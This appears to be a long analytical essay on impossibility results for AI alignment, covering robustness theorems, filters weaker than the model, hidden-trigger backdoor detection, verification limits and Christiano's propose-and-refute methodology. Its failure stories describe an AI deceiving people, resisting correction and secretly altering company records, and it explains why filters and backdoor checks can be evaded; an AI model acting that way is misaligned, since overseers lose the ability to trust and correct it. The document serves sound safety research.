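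The impossibility theorems model the conflict as a game in which a defender loses whatever an attacker gains. Suppose a company can inspect only one of its two accounts each day, and a fraudster can attack only one. An attack on an uninspected account costs the company 3 if it is the large account and 1 if it is the small one. The company's best plan is to inspect the large account at random three quarters of the time and the small one otherwise. It then loses 0.75 a day on average, whichever account the fraudster attacks. Game theorists call this a maximin strategy, because it gives the defender the best guaranteed result. The fraudster's counterpart, a minimax strategy, is to attack the large account at random a quarter of the time, which gains him 0.75 a day on average, whichever account the company inspects.

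In a game this small, both players can work out their strategies alone. With thousands of options they may need help from an AI that has far more computing power. Theorem 2 in the paper states that such an AI can't meet all three of these conditions:

- Maximal helpfulness: in every game, the AI tells the defender enough to compute her maximin strategy.
- Non-maximal harmfulness: in at least one game, the AI tells the attacker too little to compute his minimax strategy.
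- No situational awareness: the AI doesn't know who is asking, so both players can get the same advice and everything they need to interpret it.

The proof is that if the advice is public and always lets the defender compute her strategy, an equally able attacker can compute it too and then work out his own from it. In the example, suppose he attacks the large account with probability q. The company loses 1 − q on average if it inspects the large account and 3q if it inspects the small one. He needs these to be equal, so q is 1/4. In a larger game he would have many equations to solve, but the hard part is finding out which options are worth using, and he can learn that from the defender's strategy.

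The theorem covers "generic" games, in which a strategy that mixes k options never leaves the opponent with more than k equally good replies. Almost all games are generic. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can solve every problem the defender can, plus linear equations and some related problems. The result is interesting only if finding a best strategy from scratch is harder than solving such equations, because otherwise the attacker could find one without the advice. Computer scientists believe it is harder but haven't proved it.

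Mattsson and colleagues prove a similar result for a game in which the defender divides guards of different strengths between two targets. The attacker should choose each target half the time if the guards can't be divided into two groups of equal strength, and should choose one target twice as often as the other if they can. Her best strategy therefore reveals whether an equal division exists, which nobody knows a fast way to find out when there are many guards.

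The condition on help is very demanding because the defender must get full help in every game, whereas the AI can meet the very weak condition on harm by leaving the attacker short of information in just one. The theorem therefore leaves open what an AI could achieve by helping the defender slightly less.

### What the AI reveals

Mattsson and colleagues explore this with a second model, in which the players lack information instead of computing power. In one game, a treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability, and each player picks a place to search. A player who finds it alone gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both find it or both miss it, each gets 1/2.

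Without advice, each player gets 1/2 on average. If the AI tells only the defender where the treasure is, she always searches the right place. The attacker also searches there half the time, so her average rises to 3/4. If the AI tells both, they always share the treasure and her average falls back to 1/2. Because the game is symmetric, no public advice can help her.

In other games, carefully chosen public advice does help. Suppose the world is in one of four equally likely states. In states A and B, only the defender's choice matters, and she gets 1 if she chooses the option that suits the state and 0 otherwise. In states C and D, only the attacker's choice matters, and she gets 0 if he chooses the option that suits the state and 1 otherwise. The table shows her average payoff.

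| What the AI reveals to both players | In A or B | In C or D | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| The state, whatever it is | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| The state if it is A or B, otherwise the same message for C and D | 1 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

Under the last policy, the defender does as well as she would with private advice, and the attacker learns nothing he can use. But finding the best policy can be very hard in larger games, and a real AI would also have to know which facts help each of them.

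An AI on the defender's side can even hurt her if her interests and the attacker's aren't exactly opposed. Suppose a defender is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the attacker can't tell which. His best choice is a minor attack, which leaves her with a payoff of 2. If she has an AI that can publicly prove she is strong, it will do so whenever she is, because the attacker then leaves her alone and she gets 3. But when the AI is silent, the attacker can infer that she is weak, so he launches a major attack and she gets −10. Her average payoff falls from 2 to −3.5. She would be better off if the AI could promise in advance never to comment.

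In all these games the AI is already trustworthy, so the results concern misuse. Christiano's security requirement forbids an AI from turning against its operators when it receives a bad input, and the results don't show that this must happen. They are more relevant to competitiveness, because an AI that withholds advice from attackers may also have to withhold it from honest customers.

Developers can get around the theorems by finding out who is asking. OpenAI already restricts its GPT-6 Cyber model to approved customers. An AI could also ask follow-up questions that a real victim would find easy to answer, but a determined attacker could learn to imitate a victim. Mattsson and colleagues point out that the success of this approach depends on what the AI can verify and how hard it is to imitate a victim.

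### Accuracy against robustness

Security and performance can also conflict directly. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a simple classification problem. As an illustration, suppose a program has to decide whether invoices are genuine or forged. One strong clue, perhaps the supplier's telephone number, gives the right answer 95% of the time. There are also 10,000 weak clues, such as the spacing between letters. Each is a number that averages 0.03 for genuine invoices and −0.03 for forged ones, with random variation of about 1 either way, so a single weak clue is almost useless.

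Averaging all 10,000 weak clues cancels out most of the random variation, so a program that relies on the average classifies about 99.9% of invoices correctly. But an attacker who can shift every weak clue by 0.06 can make genuine invoices look forged and forged ones look genuine, which reduces the program's accuracy to about 0.1%. A program that uses only the strong clue is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack.

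The theorem covers every possible program. If p is the reliability of the strong clue and a program's ordinary error rate is at most δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δp/(1 − p).

When p is 95%, a program that is 99% accurate on ordinary invoices can be at most 19% accurate under attack, and one that is 96% accurate on ordinary invoices can be at most 76% accurate under attack.

To see why, take a genuine invoice with a correct strong clue and weak clues that the attacker has shifted. It looks exactly like an untouched forgery whose strong clue is misleading, so a program that is right about one must be wrong about the other. Strong clues mislead on 5% of untouched invoices. A program with 99% accuracy on untouched invoices can get at most a fifth of those wrong, so it can get at most a fifth of the attacked invoices with a correct strong clue right. Those make up 95% of attacked invoices,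 and a fifth of 95% is 19%.

More training data wouldn't help, because the ambiguity is in the invoices themselves. A better clue would help if it were accurate and hard to alter. The theorem also assumes that the program must always decide. If it could hold a payment for review whenever the strong clue disagreed with the weak ones, it would hold about 5% of ordinary invoices. An attacker could then cause many delays, but he could get a wrong decision on only about 5% of invoices, the ones whose strong clue already misleads. A wrong decision about an invoice is also usually an ordinary error rather than a catastrophe.

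### The size of a robust model

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove that robustness can require a much larger model. They measure it by the Lipschitz constant, L, which is the most that the output can change for each unit of change in the input. If L is small, a slight alteration to an invoice can't change the result much. For n training examples described by d numbers each, and a model with p parameters, their law is that L must be at least of the order of

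√(nd/p).

This leaves out logarithmic factors and a factor that depends on how closely the model fits the data. With a million invoices described by 100 numbers each, a model with a million parameters would have an L of at least about 10. Lowering L to 1 would take about 100 million parameters. In general, about n parameters are enough to fit the data, but fitting it smoothly takes about nd.

The law applies when the training labels contain random noise and the model's training error is below the level of that noise. The parameters must not be enormous, and small changes to them must have limited effects on the output. The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which means they are spread out so that any smooth function gives nearly the same output on most of them.

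A function that gives nearly the same output almost everywhere is unlikely to fit noisy labels that vary from one example to the next. The chance that a particular function fits them is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so it probably can't represent one that fits unless p is at least nd/L². Solving for L gives the law, L ≥ √(nd/p).

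Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on handwritten digits, though they call the comparison highly speculative. The law predicts that a robust model would need between one and ten million parameters. In the experiments, accurate and robust models appeared somewhere between 200,000 and three million parameters.

This result implies that security takes more parameters, but it doesn't prove that security is impossible. If a robust model needs 100 times as many parameters at every scale, then 99% of its parameters are there for robustness, and that share doesn't fall as Christiano's test requires. But Bubeck and Sellke offer the law as a partial explanation of why neural networks already have far more parameters than they need to fit their data. A competitor that ignores security may therefore already have many of these extra parameters.

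Developers can avoid the law by stopping training before the model starts to fit the noise. They probably can't avoid it by using data that doesn't satisfy isoperimetry, because *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a version without that assumption. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) extends the law to other cases, including examples that depend on one another.

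### Filters that are weaker than the model

Many companies try to save money by guarding a large model with a small filter. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can fail. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a set of harmful prompts such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the harmful prompts from the innocent ones. The filter can learn from the model's answers but can't see inside the model. The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption and uses the model's extra computing time, which lets it work out things that a faster filter misses.

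Another impossibility theorem shows that a filter on the model's answers can fail, even if it runs for longer than the model. The theorem uses a measure of harm that the filter cannot consult directly. For example, the harm in a complicated business plan might become clear only after someone carries out the plan.

These theorems show that some models defeat every such filter, which is much weaker than showing that all models do. Ball and colleagues accept that the models in their proofs may behave in contrived ways, but reply that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often become real ones. In 2016, for example, an attacker stole over $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum network through a flaw that had once seemed only theoretical.

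A company could avoid the result about prompts by making the filter as powerful as the model, but a filter that uses as much computation as the model fails the falling-fraction test, and the company would also need some way to align it. Giving the filter access to the model's internal activations, as the probe in Anthropic's newest classifiers has, also avoids the result and uses less computation. Developers can also limit what a system can do, as the company does with its list of confirmed payees.

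*On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay, 2026) argues that some harm will always get through when developers combine ordinary safety training with a limited filter. Training usually makes harmful answers less likely without making them impossible. If training cuts them from one answer in a thousand to one in a million, and a filter catches 99% of those, one answer in 100 million is still harmful.

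In their experiments, harmful answers became rarer as the filters got more computation, but the rate levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence, because they measured harm by looking for keywords. The argument rules out a rate of exactly zero, but a developer might be satisfied with one in a trillion. The more serious worry is that an attacker could find prompts for which the rate is much higher.

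### Detecting a hidden trigger

Access to the whole model helps a defender, but it may not be enough. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study a game in which an attacker chooses a function that answers yes or no to each input. One input is then chosen at random as the trigger. The attacker replaces the function with another from the same class that gives a different answer on the trigger but the same answer as the original on all except a fraction ε of inputs. The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and has to decide which.

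The random choice of trigger is essential. If the attacker could choose it, he could make the two cases indistinguishable.

With unlimited computation, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class of functions, and otherwise can't. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers.

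To win, the defender collects the function's answers on random inputs and learns a new function from them. If the backdoor is rare, it probably won't appear in the sample, so the new function should give the original answer on the suspicious input. The defender repeats the process many times and takes a majority vote. With a VC dimension of one million and an ε of one in a billion, the proof guarantees that the defender succeeds at least 98.5% of the time.

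This procedure can take exponentially long, so the answer changes when computation is limited. A fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions. But for the class of all circuits of moderate size, which can represent almost any practical program, no fast defence does noticeably better than guessing. This result depends on cryptographic assumptions under which an attacker can scramble a circuit so thoroughly that even its full description doesn't help the defender.

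Some classes, such as decision trees, are much easier to defend. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input and gives an answer at the end of a branch. Suppose all inputs are equally likely and a tree has at most 1,000 branches. A rare backdoor has to involve a long branch that few inputs reach, so the defender can flag any input that takes 20 or more tests. This check flags an ordinary input less than 0.1% of the time and takes no longer than running the tree once.

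So whether this kind of security is achievable with a practical amount of compute depends on the kind of model developers build. The negative result depends on someone deliberately scrambling the circuit. Ordinary training isn't designed to do that, but nobody has proved that the networks it produces are as easy to defend as decision trees.

### Programs that no program can check

Other theorems concern whether anyone can check a system before running it. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016 preprint, published in a journal in 2021) considers an AI that can run any program on input as complex as the state of the world. It argues that strict containment would require simulating that AI, and that this is infeasible even in theory.

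The argument comes from Alan Turing's halting problem. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will eventually stop. Somebody could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

We can take any program that does no harm while it runs and add an instruction to empty the company's account when it finishes. The new program does harm if and only if the original stops. A checker that could always tell whether a program does harm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem extends this result to every property of what programs compute, except those that all programs have or none have.

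These theorems rule out a single procedure that gives the right answer about every program, but they don't prevent developers from building a particular program along with a proof that it is safe. The separate program that pays only confirmed payees is an example. Even if nobody can predict what the AI will ask it to do, anyone who reads the program can see that it won't send money to an unconfirmed payee.

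A checker can also approve only programs that it can prove safe. It will reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one. The halting problem is therefore a weaker obstacle to security than it appears. However, developers who use only systems that come with a proof may be much less competitive, and the theorem can't be used to estimate by how much.

An ordinary neural network that processes an input in a fixed number of steps always stops, so a checker could in principle try every input. But an input with 300 yes-or-no features has more possible combinations than there are atoms in the observable universe. *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), as described in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026), shows that checking an alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard for simple networks, so no known method is fast on every network. For systems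 that can run any program, no method can check such a property in every case. Agarwal also proves that a finite number of observations can't generally certify such a property when the possible inputs are unlimited. Developers can try to avoid these limits by choosing networks that are easy to analyse, restricting the inputs, or relying on proofs instead of observations.

### Systems that change, and questions about themselves

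A proof about this year's system may not cover next year's. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) accepts that people can check a general AI's alignment at a single moment, but claims that no algorithm can extend that check to every change the AI might make to itself. Using another AI as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because a supervisor that is capable enough needs checking too.

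This result is relevant to Christiano's scalable requirement, but it concerns arbitrary changes. Developers could put a fixed program between the payments system and its own code, and let through only changes with a proof that payments still go to confirmed payees. Every later version would then have that property. The system could no longer modify itself arbitrarily, so it wouldn't be fully general in the theorem's sense, and it might miss some useful improvements.

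*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025), by Panigrahy and Sharan, concerns a different problem, which is that self-reference can make the properties in its title conflict. For example, suppose a system is asked whether this sentence is true: "This system will not answer yes to this question." If it answers yes, the sentence is false and the system has made a mistake. A system that never makes mistakes will therefore not answer yes, which makes the sentence true. A person who trusts the system to be accurate can work this out and say that the sentence is true, but the system can't.

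The example has little bearing on safety by itself. A system could fail to match people on questions like this and still be better than them at medicine or finance. People also face similar questions about themselves. Anyone can avoid the conflict by accepting an occasional mistake or letting the system decline a few questions.

### People who disagree

All of this assumes that the system has something definite to be aligned with. Suppose three managers each rank paying early, on time and late. The first ranks them in that order, the second prefers on time, then late, then early, and the third prefers late, then early, then on time. Two of the three prefer early to on time, two prefer on time to late, and two prefer late to early. No way of scoring the three options can agree with all three majorities.

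According to Großmann, Peter Eckersley (2018) used impossibility results about voting to show that no single objective can satisfy every reasonable demand. Dutt and colleagues cite a proof that one common type of reward model, when trained on people's comparisons, can give a higher score to an answer that is worse in every respect.

Even finding out what people think can take a lot of work. If 1,000 people have independent opinions on 500 questions, somebody has to collect 500,000 answers, and a faster computer won't reduce that number. In practice opinions overlap, so a sample is often enough.

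Christiano's definition of alignment largely avoids these results, because it concerns what a system's operators want. If the operator is a company, its owners can decide whose ranking counts. A society that wants one AI to serve everybody has a harder problem, which even a secure, competitive and scalable method would not solve.

### Claims that alignment itself is impossible

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) makes a much broader claim, that alignment through machine learning is a logical contradiction. Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a task, but Yao argues that only somebody with the full list could produce the examples needed to teach a system every safety rule. The same argument would imply that networks can't learn to recognise cats, since nobody can list all the rules for that either. Networks do learn it, because they generalise from examples.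 Their generalisation may fail on a rare input, which is a serious problem but doesn't make alignment through machine learning logically contradictory.

Yao supports the claim with five mathematical arguments of varying quality. One is that safe systems have measure zero among all possible systems, so a random choice would never produce one. The proof sketch relies on the claim that a tiny change to a network's parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. That is true at the edge of the safe region but not inside it. If a network's largest possible payment is £100, a small enough change won't push it over a limit of £1,000. The paper's experiment also fits poorly with the measure-zero claim. Of 50,000 randomly chosen policies, 186 (0.372%) met a safety threshold of 1%. This threshold is looser than the theorem's standard, but Yao presents the result as support for the theorem.

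A related argument is that safe behaviour is rare, but rarity alone doesn't show that training will fail to find it. If a task has ten yes-or-no inputs and only one safe yes-or-no answer to each combination of them, about one function in 10^308 is safe. The same calculation applies to any task of that size with a single correct answer to each combination, and training often finds the right function for such tasks because it doesn't choose functions at random.

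The result on verification is more solid. Yao argues that checking whether a policy is perfectly safe is coNP-complete, so a method that was fast for every policy would also solve many other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Yao defends the focus on the worst case by saying that a capable AI will search for unusual inputs on which safety fails. That is a good reason to worry about the worst input, but the theorem is about the worst policy, and developers can look for a policy to build that is easy to check.

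Yao is right that random experience contains too few examples of rare disasters, but a red team can construct examples of those it can recognise. Yao also claims that safety rules contain too much information for any feasible network to store, but this depends on a premise about the rules that Yao asserts without measuring. Yao also overlooks systems that stay safe by doing less.

Yao also claims that changes that improve a system's capability generally make it less safe. The experiments on safety training described earlier suggest that these conflicts exist but that developers can remove much of their effect. Yao's conclusion is weaker than the opening claim because it allows for new methods that make systems safe by construction.

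Großmann argues from other people's results and proves no central theorem of his own. He claims that alignment is poorly defined, that nobody can solve it, and that solving it wouldn't be enough. By "solve" he means giving a general guarantee for a complex system in an open-ended environment. He says that the theorems he cites describe the worst case and don't show that every restricted system is hard to verify. He also accepts that narrow, well-specified problems may be solvable. The paper's title is therefore a considerably stronger claim than the theorems prove.

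His point that rare failures add up in a heavily used system is stronger, as the invoice examples showed. He also argues that a group of well-aligned AI systems can produce bad results together. If many companies' systems withdraw money from the same bank because they see others doing it, they can cause a bank run even though each may be doing what its operators want. Christiano's three requirements don't cover this problem, so a method could meet them all without solving it.

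### What each theorem covers

| Result | What it rules out | Requirement it bears on | A way to escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattsson and colleagues | Full help for defenders that doesn't also help equally able attackers, when advice is public | Competitive, for protection against misuse | Find out who is asking, or help slightly less |
| Tsipras and colleagues | Very high accuracy both with and without an attack, on certain data | Secure against competitive | Find clues that are hard to alter, or allow the system not to decide |
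| Bubeck and Sellke | A small model that fits noisy data closely and smoothly | Secure against competitive | Use a larger model, or stop training earlier |
| Ball and colleagues | A fast outside filter that protects every model | Secure against competitive | Look inside the model, or restrict its actions |
| Christiano and colleagues | A fast way to detect triggers in arbitrary circuits | Secure | Use models with a simpler structure |
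| Alfonseca and colleagues | A checker that recognises harm in every program | Secure | Build a program together with its proof |
| *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* | A certificate that survives every possible self-modification | Scalable | Allow only changes that come with a proof |
| Yao, on verification | A fast check that works for every policy, unless a widely held belief about computation is wrong | Secure | Choose policies that are easy to check |

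None of these theorems addresses all three requirements as Christiano defined them. Several show that security requires lower accuracy on ordinary inputs, a larger model or more filtering time on a particular kind of problem, but they don't compare the best aligned system with the best unaligned one. In most of them, any error or any harmful answer also counts as a failure, whereas Christiano asks only that the system avoid catastrophe. To rule out his whole programme, a theorem would have to show that, beyond some level of capability, every method that prevents catastrophe on all inputs uses a share of the budget that never falls towards zero.

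## Whether to look for an impossibility result first

No existing theorem comes close to ruling out Christiano's whole programme, so researchers have to decide how much effort to spend looking for one that does. In *Directions and desiderata for AI alignment*, Christiano writes that if the requirements turn out to be impossible to meet, the "first order of business" should be to understand clearly why. He doesn't make the much stronger claim that researchers should look for a proof of impossibility before they build anything.

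### Trying until something blocks the way

Christiano plans to try to meet the requirements until a hard obstruction appears. In 2017 he didn't see one. He thinks it is very hard to say in advance what is possible, so until he sees an obstruction he gives a significant probability that the problem is feasible or "almost possible", meaning that the requirements would need only slight weakening. He doesn't want other work to wait for the answer. In the same post, he encourages funders to support existing research programmes and says that the field lacks time and labour more than ideas.

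The history of debate shows why it would be hard to start with an impossibility proof. Researchers found the problem of false arguments whose flaw nobody can find only after they had started working on debate. Someone looking for an impossibility proof in 2017 would hardly have known to ask about this problem, because the question only makes sense once there is a proposal to examine.

### What an obstruction would be worth

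Christiano expects that understanding an obstruction in detail would show researchers which part of the problem matters most, let them design less ambitious methods around it, and let people build institutions to cope with whatever alignment methods can't do.

Suppose somebody proved that preventing catastrophe on every input always takes at least 30% of the budget, however powerful the system. Researchers could stop looking for a method whose safety share of the budget falls to zero and try to get close to 30%. Governments would know that any safety agreement has to hold even though developers could always save at least that much by breaking it. A proof that the minimum was 1% would also show that the strict requirements are impossible, but it would hardly matter. Christiano therefore wants to know "exactly how impossible" the requirements are.

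Distributed computing has a well-known example of a useful impossibility result. The CAP theorem, which Eric Brewer conjectured in 2000 and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch proved in 2002, is about data that several computers store together. No such system can guarantee all three of these properties:

- Consistency: every reader sees the latest change.
- Availability: every request to a working computer gets an answer.
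- Partition tolerance: the system keeps its other guarantees even when the computers can't reach one another.

Suppose a company keeps a copy of its £1,000 bank balance on each of two computers, one in London and one in Leeds, and the link between them fails. A £900 payment is then made and recorded only in London. If someone checks the balance in Leeds, the computer there can either report £1,000, which is wrong, or wait until the link is restored. Better software can't avoid this choice, because the record of the payment hasn't reached Leeds.

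Designers can't prevent every broken network link, so they have to choose what to give up when one breaks. A system for large payments might reject requests, while an online shop might accept orders and correct any mistakes later. Designers kept building distributed databases after the theorem was proved, but it let them stop looking for a perfect one and instead work out which property each application could do without.

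The CAP theorem has a short proof because its three properties are exactly defined. Christiano's requirements aren't, and the theorem gives no reason to think that they conflict in the same way. But researchers can sometimes settle a smaller question. According to *Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, Christiano asked whether adversarial behaviour would disappear if developers required systems to be as efficient as possible, measured by the length of the circuit's description. Hubinger answered that it wouldn't, which rules out one approach but doesn't show that alignment is impossible.

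### Years of work with no answer

Rohin Shah's main objection, in his comment on the 2019 repost, is that the requirements could be impossible to meet without anyone being able to find this out. He imagines researchers who spend several years trying to build a secure system. Nobody can build one that people can know is robust, but the researchers never discover the obstruction, so they keep trying. Meanwhile, every system that developers train in practice turns out to be robust enough never to fail catastrophically, so most of the researchers' work was useless.

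This depends on the difference between a system being safe and its users knowing that it is safe. A payments system might have no input that makes it empty the company's account, but the company could need billions of tests to become confident of that, as the invoice tests showed.

Shah thought a good outcome was likely without a strict solution. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (August 2019), he gave an "extremely rough" estimate of a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, even without extra work from people concerned about the long-term future. He made this estimate before taking other researchers' opinions into account. It supports his objection, but it leaves about a 10% chance of extinction, so work that helps only in those cases could still be well worth doing. The estimate also doesn't cover catastrophes that people survive.

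Shah also put his objection another way, saying he was pessimistic about conceptual thinking, which seemed to him the main way to find a fundamental obstruction. Theory and experiments can build intuitions about what is hard, but he doubted that either would produce the definite knowledge Christiano wanted, because the real world is so complicated. He was less confident in this version because he could think of a few cases where conceptual thinking had been very important.

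The later theorems on hidden triggers give some support to his doubt. They are definite results, but about a much narrower question than whether alignment is possible.

### Propose an algorithm, then find out how it fails

Christiano later described a way of working that doesn't need a proof in either direction. In *My research methodology* (2021), he alternates between thinking of a plausible alignment algorithm and a plausible story about how it fails. He most wants to avoid egregious misalignment, his term for an AI strategically deceiving people and resisting their attempts to correct it. A single plausible story is enough for him to reject an algorithm, even if the events in it are unlikely. He also rejects an algorithm if he can tell a story in which it is uncompetitive.

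He begins with the unaligned benchmark, which fails because the system can control what its human raters see.

The next algorithm gives the raters AI assistants, as amplification and debate do. In the failure story, training searches through a huge number of models of the world and keeps one that predicts well. This model also predicts things that nobody can observe directly, such as which program is running on a computer at the company's bank. The search was much more complex than anything the finished AI can do when it answers a question, so nobody can split it into pieces for the assistants. A company that refuses to use a model it can't check will lose to rivals that use it. If the company uses the model, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of sight alter the company's records, and the assistants may have no way to tell.

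Christiano's third algorithm, imitative generalization, searches only for models that people can understand, perhaps with help. People must find the model plausible and be able to use it to predict the data. Christiano wondered whether training might then find a model that describes the world only in terms of atoms. Such a model could predict next month's financial report by simulating the computer that stores it, without any reference to money. A statement about which arrangements of atoms mean "the account is empty" would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search would leave it out.

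Christiano found that this story contradicts itself, because a computer can't run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer. But the same problem would arise if a model used concepts that are simpler than atoms and still unfamiliar to people. He decided that this version probably could happen, so he went back to looking for a better algorithm.

If every algorithm fails, Christiano examines the failure stories in more detail. Some may turn out to be impossible, and he may exclude others by adding an explicit assumption about the world. If he still can't find an algorithm, he tries to combine the stories into a general account of why alignment could be impossible. He calls this a second kind of "victory condition". Looking for a method and looking for an obstruction are then the same work, so researchers don't have to decide which to do first.

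### Why reject a method over an unlikely story?

Most techniques for avoiding egregious misalignment depend on detailed facts about what neural networks learn, how they generalise and how they change with scale. Christiano would prefer a method that works whatever those facts turn out to be. He also expects this to make some of the research easier, because thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often quicker than working out how it will behave in practice. Researchers can use simple or extreme examples, because the algorithm should work in those cases too. And a method that avoids failure across a very wide range of imagined cases is more likely to work on future AI, whatever form it takes.

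Christiano doubts that a method that fails for simple reasoning will work for complicated reasoning, so he considers his simple examples relevant even though no real network will reason purely about atoms. A larger and messier model is more likely to have some part that people can understand, but it is also more likely to have parts that they can't.

In *My research methodology*, Paul Christiano puts the chance of finding an alignment strategy with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. Part of his optimism comes from theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he thinks people surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand clearly why they can't. The P versus NP problem is an exception, but even there researchers have learned why some kinds of proof are hard to find.

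His other reason is an intuition that egregious misalignment should be avoidable. He compares such misalignment to a malicious file that records everything you type once you unzip it. Programmers should be able to prevent that without knowing everything about how compression works. Critics in the comments replied that misalignment is the normal result of strong optimisation for almost any goal. One reader pointed out that most possible bridge designs would also collapse, yet new bridges rarely do. Someone replied that nobody can yet sketch the AI equivalent of a bridge that stays up. That seems a fair reply, but it shows only that the problem is unsolved.

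### Does this answer Shah?

Shah commented on the 2021 post that he was "super on board" with the general method. The method avoids part of his objection because Christiano wants theoretical and applied research to continue in parallel. If ordinary systems turn out to be robust, applied researchers can discover this while the theorists are still stuck. The theorists may also produce useful "hard cases", simple situations in which misalignment seems inevitable, even if they prove nothing.

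But Christiano's own estimates, though too rough for exact subtraction, suggest that he considers the inconclusive result Shah fears quite likely. He thinks there may be a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and only empirical work matters. That leaves about 25% for an important theoretical insight that explains the failure if the chance of finding a good strategy is 25%, and nothing if that chance is 50%.

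He also agrees with Shah that developers may get by without a strict solution. In a reply to one critic, he wrote that his optimism comes much less from new alignment techniques than from the hope that "winging it" works long enough for early AI systems to completely change the situation.

Failing to find a good algorithm is weak evidence that none exists. Suppose one is as likely to exist as not, and that if it exists, each year of work has a 10% chance of finding it. After ten years without success, the probability that it exists has fallen only from 50% to 26%.

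Looking for failures can give a clearer answer. Suppose a proposed algorithm has a 50% chance of being flawed, and each year of criticism has a 50% chance of exposing the flaw if there is one. After three years of criticism without a failure story, the chance that the algorithm is flawed falls to 11%. But if a fifth of flaws are ones nobody would think of, the chance is 23% after three years and will stay above 16% however long the critics keep trying.

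The method also relies on judgement about which stories are plausible. Shah asked how compelling a failure story has to be before researchers should look for a new algorithm. He noted that people had known for years about hard cases for iterated amplification, such as translating between two languages when the people involved speak only one of them. Christiano replied that his bar is low, and that a story is basically plausible until something proves it implausible. Yet he remembered discussing the translation example in about 2016 and still thinking, until mid-2017, that something like iterated amplification could work without too many big changes. He had hoped that the necessary learning could happen inside the tree of helpers. A researcher may therefore treat the same story as a detail to fix or as a reason to start again, depending on what they expect to be fixable.

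Christiano concedes that his problem statement is "incredibly imprecise". He compares this to the early days of modern cryptography, when researchers didn't yet have exact definitions of security and told stories about how someone might learn a secret. Alignment may develop in the same way, but a story about the world can never be as precise as a story about a mathematical object. Until someone finds better definitions, a general account of why every algorithm fails may explain a lot without being a proof.

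### Arguing that one system is safe enough

A company that has to decide whether to use an AI system this year can't wait for a general answer. It can instead write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already write safety cases.

For the payments system, the main claim might be that the chance of a loss above £50,000 in the next year is below 1%. The argument could rest on three premises:

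- The separate program sends money only to confirmed payees.
- Staff confirm every new payee by telephone.
- The AI can't alter the program or the list.

The company could support the first premise with a proof, the second with an audit and the third with attempts to break in. A reviewer could challenge each premise. If each premise independently has a 99% chance of being true, there is a 3% chance that at least one is false. The company would also have to show that a false premise would lead to a large loss less than about a third of the time, or find better evidence for the premises.

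*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) has a similar aim. It proposes that developers give users evidence that their agents are "sufficiently aligned" to be trusted, and describes five sources of evidence: design choices, testing, interpretability, formal verification and theoretical guarantees. Developers can combine these, so a weakness in one doesn't necessarily defeat the whole argument.

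This standard is easier to meet than Christiano's three requirements. The list of confirmed payees is uncompetitive, and a future AI might be able to manipulate the staff, but neither fact makes the case wrong for this year's system. But the company has to write a new case when the system changes. If new generations arrive faster than it can write careful cases, it will have to wait, use an old system or accept a weaker argument.

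A safety case is also useful only if someone is willing to reject it when it is weak. If the company uses the system anyway, the safety case made no difference. A company in a race will be under pressure to do this.

Shah's distinction between being safe and knowing it also matters here. A strict reviewer will reject a robust system if nobody can show that it is robust. A less strict reviewer could accept ordinary test results, but those are weak evidence about a system that may recognise tests or face attackers.

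Christiano's method could eventually lead to something similar. At best he expects convincing arguments and several years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure story, not a literal proof of safety. One commenter suggested a more demanding standard, a written argument whose premises are concrete and very likely to be true. Christiano saw that as a later stage. After failing for a while to find a failure story, researchers could try to explain why there can't be one. That explanation would be a safety case for a whole method, and developers could reuse it for many systems as long as its assumptions held.

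### What each course would produce

The table compares the three courses. In the third and fourth columns, the requirements are impossible to meet. Researchers can prove this in the third but not in the fourth.

| Course | Requirements feasible | Infeasible, provably | Infeasible, without proof | Little time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seek an impossibility proof first | No proof, though failed attempts may give clues to a method | A clear account of what to give up | Possibly years with no result | Other work waits for a proof that may come too late |
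| Propose and refute | A good chance of a method on paper, which then needs a lot of engineering | Hard cases, and possibly a proof | Hard cases and failure stories, but no clear answer | Early insights, but perhaps no finished method |
| Safety cases | Decisions about particular systems, with no general method | Decisions about particular systems, perhaps at a rising cost | The same, without knowing why the cost is rising | Usable soon, if developers hold back systems with weak cases |

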